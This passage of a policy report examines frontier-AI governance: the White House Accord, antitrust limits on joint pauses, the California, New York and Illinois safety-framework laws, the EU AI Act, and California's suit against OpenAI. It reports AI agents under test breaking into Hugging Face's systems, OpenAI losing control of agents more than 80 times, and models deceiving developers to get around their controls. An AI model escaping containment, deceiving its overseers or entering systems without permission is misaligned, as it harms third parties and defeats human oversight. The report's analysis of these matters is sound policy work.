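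Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because Anthropic chose METR itself. METR's role is to check, report and advise, so its main sanction is a bad report, though that could still matter to customers and legislators. Its reports could also help in a race between developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that slowing down together is harder when rivals learn late about each other's internal models. An evaluator free to publish could shorten that delay, for example by reporting whether Anthropic really waits 14 days before it uses a new model to build better ones.

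### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the one-page text that carries the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the signatories on 29 September were Trump, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company agreed to have:

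- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

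AP noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open the possibility that lawmakers would "over time" turn the four steps into law. The Accord does not limit the speed of development, so it is closer to Amodei's first step than to his second.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) noted that the Accord had no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump instead called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it.

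On 3 December the six companies met members of the administration's AI task force and set dates, according to a White House statement cited by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies undertook |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
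| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

These deadlines make the Accord easier to check than the White House promises of 2023. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor, but judging the auditor's quality will be much harder.

Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories never defined who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep the promise by hiring either an outside firm or one that had helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the signatories left these points undefined.

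The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, which is supposed to make sure that the company fixes any problems. A board could always have done that. The four layers don't require anyone to publish the findings or show them to the government or the other signatories, so Birch would not learn from Alder's audit whether Alder was being careful. They also give no one outside the company the power to stop a release.

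Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but are not among the six signatories. Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not signed either.

### Why a joint pause could be illegal

When rivals agree to slow down, they may break antitrust law, the American name for competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

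The risk therefore depends on what the developers agree to do. The table follows Felstead's analysis in his two 2026 articles.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Each company pauses on its own | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Joint safety research or testing | Usually the rule of reason, with more doubt about unreleased models |
| Sharing information on cyber threats | Exempt under a 2015 law |
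| Separate contracts with one auditor who triggers pauses | Easier to defend than a joint agreement, though one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| Formal agreement to pause | May be illegal per se |
| Pause required by statute | Little risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause will hold only if it has commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating. Those features are also a plaintiff's best evidence that the companies had an agreement.

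Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing. But he expects a company's lawyers to worry about years of litigation whatever the result.

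Damages could be large, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a six-month joint pause made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 50 million customers, their losses would total $600 million, and the developers could owe $1.8 billion.

Even OpenAI's Charter may raise a competition law problem. In it, the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A promise only to stop competing would be unilateral, but Felstead points out that assistance presumably needs the rival's consent, and at that point there might be an unlawful agreement.

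### A lawsuit and the possible exemptions

Amodei foresaw the problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

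Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They cite the employees' July statement as an earlier sign of coordination. Huamani reported that they object only to collective restraint, not to each company slowing down on its own.

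The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, and it is not obvious that several chief executives made one by publicly praising the same essay. The suit still shows the limits of a waiver. Federal agencies can choose not to prosecute, but Felstead notes that their restraint does not bind state attorneys general, and customers can also bring class actions. The president's support for the Accord may not protect the signatories either. Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that their plan to meet regularly and set standards may itself raise antitrust concerns.

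Existing exemptions protect joint research more than agreements to limit development. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and damages are limited to the actual loss, which would be $600 million rather than $1.8 billion in the example above. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a transparent procedure with a time limit. Congress could also extend the 2015 exemption for cyber threats to other dangers from frontier models.

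The enforcement agencies have given developers little guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors as out of date in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into whether to issue new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect safety collaboration among AI developers. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, though this takes more effort.

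Competition law gives advocates of binding rules another argument, because a statutory duty to pause would remove most of the legal risk that an industry agreement carries. This does not prove that only a mandate can work, since Congress could instead pass a narrow exemption and let the developers agree on the rules themselves. The developers would still have to bring in companies that had not signed and find a way to punish cheating.

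### Who gains from a slower race

Some critics suspect that talk of safety protects the companies already ahead. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Ferguson has warned against corporations that use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would give them an anti-competitive "moat". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the state newspaper China Daily complained that the proposed "club" had written its membership rules before naming its members.

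Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on a plan from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Sacks worries instead about regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that he told Amodei in August that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences, with long queues for approval and a handicap in competing with China.

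Amodei gave the suspicion some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An arrangement that keeps companies in their current order is attractive to the leader. But a limit on the pace of development does not protect leaders the way a costly approval process does, because companies outside the limit can catch up. It protects the leaders only if it also binds the companies behind them.

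Safety is another reason a joint pause needs those companies. An agreement that covers more rivals works better as a safety measure but also looks more like a cartel. Felstead therefore opposes a general exemption for AI developers and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

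## Laws that require developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks

Developers that agree among themselves on safety rules risk an antitrust suit, but obeying a statute carries little such risk. Three American states have passed statutes on frontier models. These require each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but do not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

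California passed the first of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets two thresholds for who must comply, one for training compute and one for revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers need a framework, so a new company that had raised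 billions to train a frontier model but sold very little would have lighter duties.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which models pass the computing test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, includes estimates from May 2026 in which only three models pass, all made by xAI or OpenAI. That count is probably too low, since Anthropic has written a framework specifically to comply with SB 53.

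The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards when its assessments call for them
- reviewing those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
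- updating the framework, and what triggers an update
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that its staff follow these procedures
- managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

The law sets no minimum for any of these. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control. The definition excludes information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model. If Birch's chatbot gives the same virus instructions as Alder's, Alder therefore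 cannot use that fact to claim that its own instructions pose no catastrophic risk.

When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

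Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, and the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone, its developer must report it only if the damage is catastrophic or the model deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

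SB 53 gives the state no inspectors, so the state depends partly on whistleblowers. Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents may report a serious danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the people who use it.

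A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, makes a false statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so the maximum total penalty depends on whether a court treats a month of unfiltered answers as one violation or many. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

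### Breaking a framework and rewriting it

Suppose Alder, a large frontier developer, has published a framework that requires filters on any model that answers more than 60 of the company's 100 laboratory questions. Its new model scores 65, and the filters will take two months to build.

If Alder releases the model without filters, it breaks its framework and the attorney general can sue. But its directors can raise the threshold to seventy on 1 March and release the model without filters on 2 March, with a report that gives the test results. They have until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification, in which they write that several of the questions turned out to test textbook knowledge. Alder has then complied with SB 53.

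The law does not require the justification to be good. The attorney general could act if Alder had invented its reason, but not merely because the reason was weak. Alder could admit that it dropped the filters to avoid losing customers after Birch released a similar model without them. Or it could add a clause to its framework beforehand that allowed it to drop filters when a competitor did, and it would then be following the framework.

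A company can use SB 53 to bind itself more tightly. If Alder's framework promised a month's public notice before any change, skipping the notice would violate the law, but the law doesn't require Alder to make that promise.

SB 53 therefore strengthens a developer's promise only until the developer changes or withdraws it. Alder cannot ignore its framework without risking a lawsuit, and Birch will learn of any published change within a month. That helps in a stag hunt but is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because Alder can still lawfully change its framework and go fast.

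Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The pledge was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, not in the framework it had written for California, but this made little difference because SB 53 would only have required Anthropic to publish the new text and give a reason, and it did both. OpenAI, however, slowed its work on Astra in August because its framework required it to, although it could have rewritten the framework first.

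### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law. Lawmakers in both states declared, in the same words, that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

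New York is stricter than California in two respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a state office. A company that is careless about safety can still meet this condition by filing the paperwork and paying the fees. According to CSIS, legislators dropped whistleblower protections and a duty to use outside evaluators from the final version of New York's act.

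Illinois kept a requirement for independent audits in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and large developers must undergo an annual third-party audit from 1 January 2028. This is the first such duty in American law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The normal deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), but 15 days according to CSIS, whose analysis ends in June.

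Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a step from transparency to verification. The auditor verifies whether the developer complies with its own framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. An auditor at Alder would check that every model scoring above seventy had filters, but would have no duty to assess whether seventy was a sensible threshold. Outside certification of American chemical companies may have had a similar weakness. Illinois auditors would still catch a company that quietly ignored its framework, whereas under SB 53 the violation might come to light only if an employee reported it.

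### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The European AI Office can also bring smaller models under these rules. By the estimates in CSIS's comparison, around fifteen models fell between the two thresholds in May 2026. Developers of covered models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out.

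These four duties are broadly worded, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most powerful models, requires signatories to get outside evaluations unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. CSIS reports that developers objected that this went beyond the Act, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led work on that part of the Code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

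OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Alder could raise its threshold in Europe too, but it would still have a legal duty to mitigate the risk. Regulators could decide that a model scoring sixty-five needed filters even if Alder's framework did not require them. It is uncertain how often they would overrule a developer, because the Act describes the duty loosely. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter of the year, that is about $2 billion, or 2,000 times the Californian maximum for one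 violation.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Full duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | The same | The same | Models above 10^25 operations, or that the AI Office designates |
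| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | The same | The same | Assess and mitigate risks; signatories also follow the Code |
| Room to amend | Any change, with published reasons within 30 days | Developer may revise its framework | Developer may revise its framework | Developer may revise its framework but not the Act's duties |
| Outside check | Optional | Optional | Annual audit from 2028 | Optional under the Act; required by the Code, with exceptions |

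### Voluntary frameworks as a first stage

Defenders of voluntary action can cite SB 53 as a success for their approach. California's legislature noted in the act that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". It made these frameworks compulsory because not every developer reported consistently. Wildeford had described a similar path from company practice to law seven months earlier.

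Wildeford argues that companies need to show that a practice works before it becomes law, because good rules are hard to write, especially when legislators have to anticipate the problems. He cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires environmental reviews of major projects, as a warning. Some reviews take four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that would have helped the environment. A practice that companies have already tried is less likely to go wrong in this way. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a free-market position. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

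Wildeford also thinks voluntary commitments can acquire legal force in court. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a safeguard that most developers adopt can become the standard for the rest. Because SB 53 does not limit rights under existing law, an accident victim could still sue for negligence and use the published frameworks as evidence.

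The sequence of events fits Wildeford's account, but the companies were not the only influence. CSIS traces the computing threshold in most state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order. It also found that the same few companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on both the American bills and the European Code, so the rules developed alongside company practice.

SB 53 requires only part of what companies had promised voluntarily. At the AI Seoul Summit, they pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their own threshold, and the law has no equivalent requirement. A developer covered by the law must describe how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but it need not promise to cancel the release if they are inadequate.

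Supporters of SB 53 expect it to produce the evidence that a better law would need. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that acting too early locks in bad policy, while acting too late leaves people exposed to serious danger. They think disclosure eases this dilemma and call the law a "critical first step" that should not be the last. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the reports.

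That benefit is still mostly a prediction. The Office of Emergency Services need not publish its first annual summary of incidents until January 2027, and the summary will be anonymous. The underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature. Each year from 2027, another state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of who is covered, but it need not review whether the rules are strict enough.

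Wildeford's main doubt is whether there is enough time to turn voluntary practice into law, as aviation did over decades. A dam collapse in Pennsylvania in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it. Illinois will require its first audits more than four years after Anthropic first published its framework, and developers now release several new models a year.

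### Whether weak laws hold back stronger ones

The opposite argument is that publish-and-follow laws let companies write their own rules and then make stronger rules seem unnecessary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, makes the first point in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them in the past two years. The claim about existing law is right for the United States but too strong for the European Union, where the duty to mitigate risks does not depend on the developer's framework.

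The laws may also reward vagueness. If Alder promises filters above sixty correct answers, the attorney general can prove that it broke the promise, but almost nobody could prove that it broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards". There is a little evidence that developers keep the legal text apart from their main policy. Anthropic has a framework for California, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the three states' laws on the same day that the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Companies can have other reasons to write a separate legal document, so a better test would be whether their promises become less specific over the next few years.

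Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) instead wants federal officials to examine each large developer from the outset, checking both that its framework is adequate and that the company follows it. It argues that without such checks, the minimum safety standard consists of "developer-made promises".

The second half of the argument, that weak laws relieve the pressure for strong ones, has less support so far. Illinois passed its stricter law nine months after SB 53, almost unanimously and despite a threat from President Trump, as Fortune (2026) reported. The legislature voted in May, before the public learned that AI models had broken into real companies, so the summer's scandals cannot explain the vote. SB 53 also did not displace California's stronger bill, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely,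 and CSIS found that none of the newer state bills revived this requirement.

Public demand does not seem to have fallen either. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He sees the president's veto as the main obstacle in Congress. By his count the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so overriding a veto would take up to 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. He fears that a bill that wins that many Republican votes could be too weak to be useful. If he is right, strong federal rules are missing because the president and Republicans in Congress can block them, and repealing SB 53 would not bring them closer.

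Even so, the state laws may have narrowed what legislators consider. CSIS concluded that the heaviest approaches failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Even under the Illinois audit, the company decides what its framework contains. The evidence best fits the crowding-out argument on the content of frameworks, because legislators have added checks on whether developers keep their promises without setting standards for what they must promise.

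A weak federal law could preempt stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would make the states' approach national and displace certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would also have overridden some state rules. After the draft leaked that autumn, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, repeated the company's position that Congress should override state safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard". thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft had not contained one. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the draft to make clearer that states keep a role, including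 in setting standards for independent evaluators.

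## How the publish-and-follow laws have been enforced so far

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force, so nearly all the American evidence on enforcement comes from there. By late November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued one frontier developer, OpenAI, over the safety of its testing, but under older, more general laws.

### The frameworks written for California

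Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy at the time had no threshold for cyberattacks, which it left for further study. If Anthropic had kept its pledge to pause in writing but ignored it, California could have sued for breach of a framework only if the compliance framework contained the same pledge.

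OpenAI published its own document for the state laws in May 2026. By then it had faced a complaint about its main voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having High cyber ability. Within days the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, alleged that OpenAI had broken the Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53. The framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of such a model, and the group argued that OpenAI had not put them in place.

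OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute is about a sentence that OpenAI wrote and could lawfully have amended before the release. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge to hold OpenAI to the sentence's plain wording, perhaps for a penalty of $1 million.

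### Why SB 53 missed the July break-in

California concluded that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

KQED gave two reasons. The law makes developers report incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the break-in did neither. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Hugging Face found that the agents in the break-in had reached five customer datasets.

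The second reason is open to dispute. SB 53 treats a model's deception of its developer as an incident unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so a lawyer could argue that the test was not designed to elicit deception. But the state would still have had to show that the agents deceived the company and that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

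KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to mention it. There is now a partial answer for OpenAI. The company told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Most were probably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but the public had heard of only about a third of them, and the full number came out because the state had opened an investigation. The confidential summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires developers to send may have given officials some earlier warning, but nobody outside can check. Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a source of evidence, though they say California still has several things to fix, including the reporting of serious incidents.

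Some people blame the governor's veto of SB 1047, the stronger bill of 2024. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto had set state AI policy back by about two years. An audit might have prevented the break-in, but only if the auditor had tested whether OpenAI's research systems were isolated, as OpenAI believed they were.

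### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials turned to their general powers. On 3 August Brenna Bird, the attorney general of Iowa, announced that she and 14 colleagues from other states were demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In their letter, they complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was actually isolated. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. On 30 September he served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of what the California Attorney General's Office called a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents.

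He sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the nonprofit and the company. There are two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
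- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not include a separate claim under SB 53. Its first page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. But some of the accusations are close to what SB 53 prohibits. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that its assurances about safety were misleading. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" practice, he could also use a breach of SB 53 to support his claim under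 that law.

Bonta has not publicly explained why he chose the older laws, but they have clear advantages. He does not have to show that OpenAI broke a particular sentence of a framework, and he can ask for more than a fine. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. The civil penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

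He also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is accurate, the subpoenas did not get the state enough information to judge the risk, even after an attack that OpenAI itself had called a "warning shot".

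OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, and that it wanted practical safety standards "for the entire industry" (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI had similarly asked California for more regulation in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

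He has a point about competition, but it does not answer the allegations. An order that made only OpenAI rebuild its test environments would delay it while Anthropic and Google carried on, even though both had disclosed break-ins by their own models. An order against one company restrains its rivals only by showing them that they could face one too.

No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the case. In his newsletter on 22 November, Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The lawsuit in effect accuses OpenAI of joining a race to the bottom. That accusation is unproven, but the case could eventually test it, since a court can make OpenAI produce internal documents on what it expected a delay to cost.

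The suit also shows that a state will sue a company it depends on. California's AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total, and half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### Europe's powers since August

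The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. In the preceding year, it told companies that signed the Code of Practice that it would treat them as acting in good faith even if they did not meet every commitment immediately.

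A fine within the first four months was unlikely because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings to the developer and hear the developer's reply. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Under the Act, a developer that ignores a request for information, or answers it misleadingly, can be fined for that alone, up to the same maximum as for breaking the safety rules. In California, by contrast, Bonta had to include his complaint about OpenAI's answers in a lawsuit about something else.

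### Fines compared with revenue

The table compares the maximum fines with two levels of annual revenue. The first is $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's full duties. The second is $67.2 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The middle row assumes that a court counts each of OpenAI's 80 admitted incidents as one violation by each of two defendants, for a total of $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500).

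| | Maximum | Company earning $500 million | Company earning $67.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.2% of revenue, or 18 hours' worth | 0.0015%, or 8 minutes' worth |
| Unfair Competition Law, 160 violations | $400,000 | 0.08%, or 7 hours' worth | 0.0006%, or 3 minutes' worth |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3%, or 11 days' worth | 3% ($2 billion), or 11 days' worth |

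Suppose Alder has annual revenue of $67.2 billion and would need two months to build its filters. It expects releasing without them to raise its revenue by 1% over those two months, or $112 million. If the regulator catches one offender in four, the fine has to exceed $448 million for the expected penalty to outweigh that gain.

Under SB 53, a court would have to find 448 separate violations and impose the maximum penalty for each to deter the breach. The maximum European fine is enough, provided that the Commission would really impose at least 22% of it. But even a certain fine of 3% of revenue would not deter a breach worth 5%. Only the power to withdraw a model would deter that breach, because withdrawal takes away the gain.

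Bonta's demand that OpenAI give up its profits also grows with the gain, but it may not deter violations that often go uncaught. If the state catches one offender in four and takes back only what the offender gained, Alder can still expect to keep three quarters of the $112 million on average. The profit from an unsafe test is also hard to measure, because a test brings in no revenue.

The total penalty under the Unfair Competition Law depends on how a court counts violations. In a California case about surgical mesh, a trial court found about 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson, mostly in its marketing, and fined it $344 million, which an appeals court cut to $302 million. If a court found that OpenAI and its parent had each made 200,000 misleading communications about safety, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion (200,000 × 2 × $2,500 per violation). A law with small fines per violation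 can therefore cost a company more than a law with large ones, but only if the company misled people on a large scale. A company that ran dangerous tests and made no promises about them would face a much smaller penalty.

### Whether publicity and lawsuits deter more than fines

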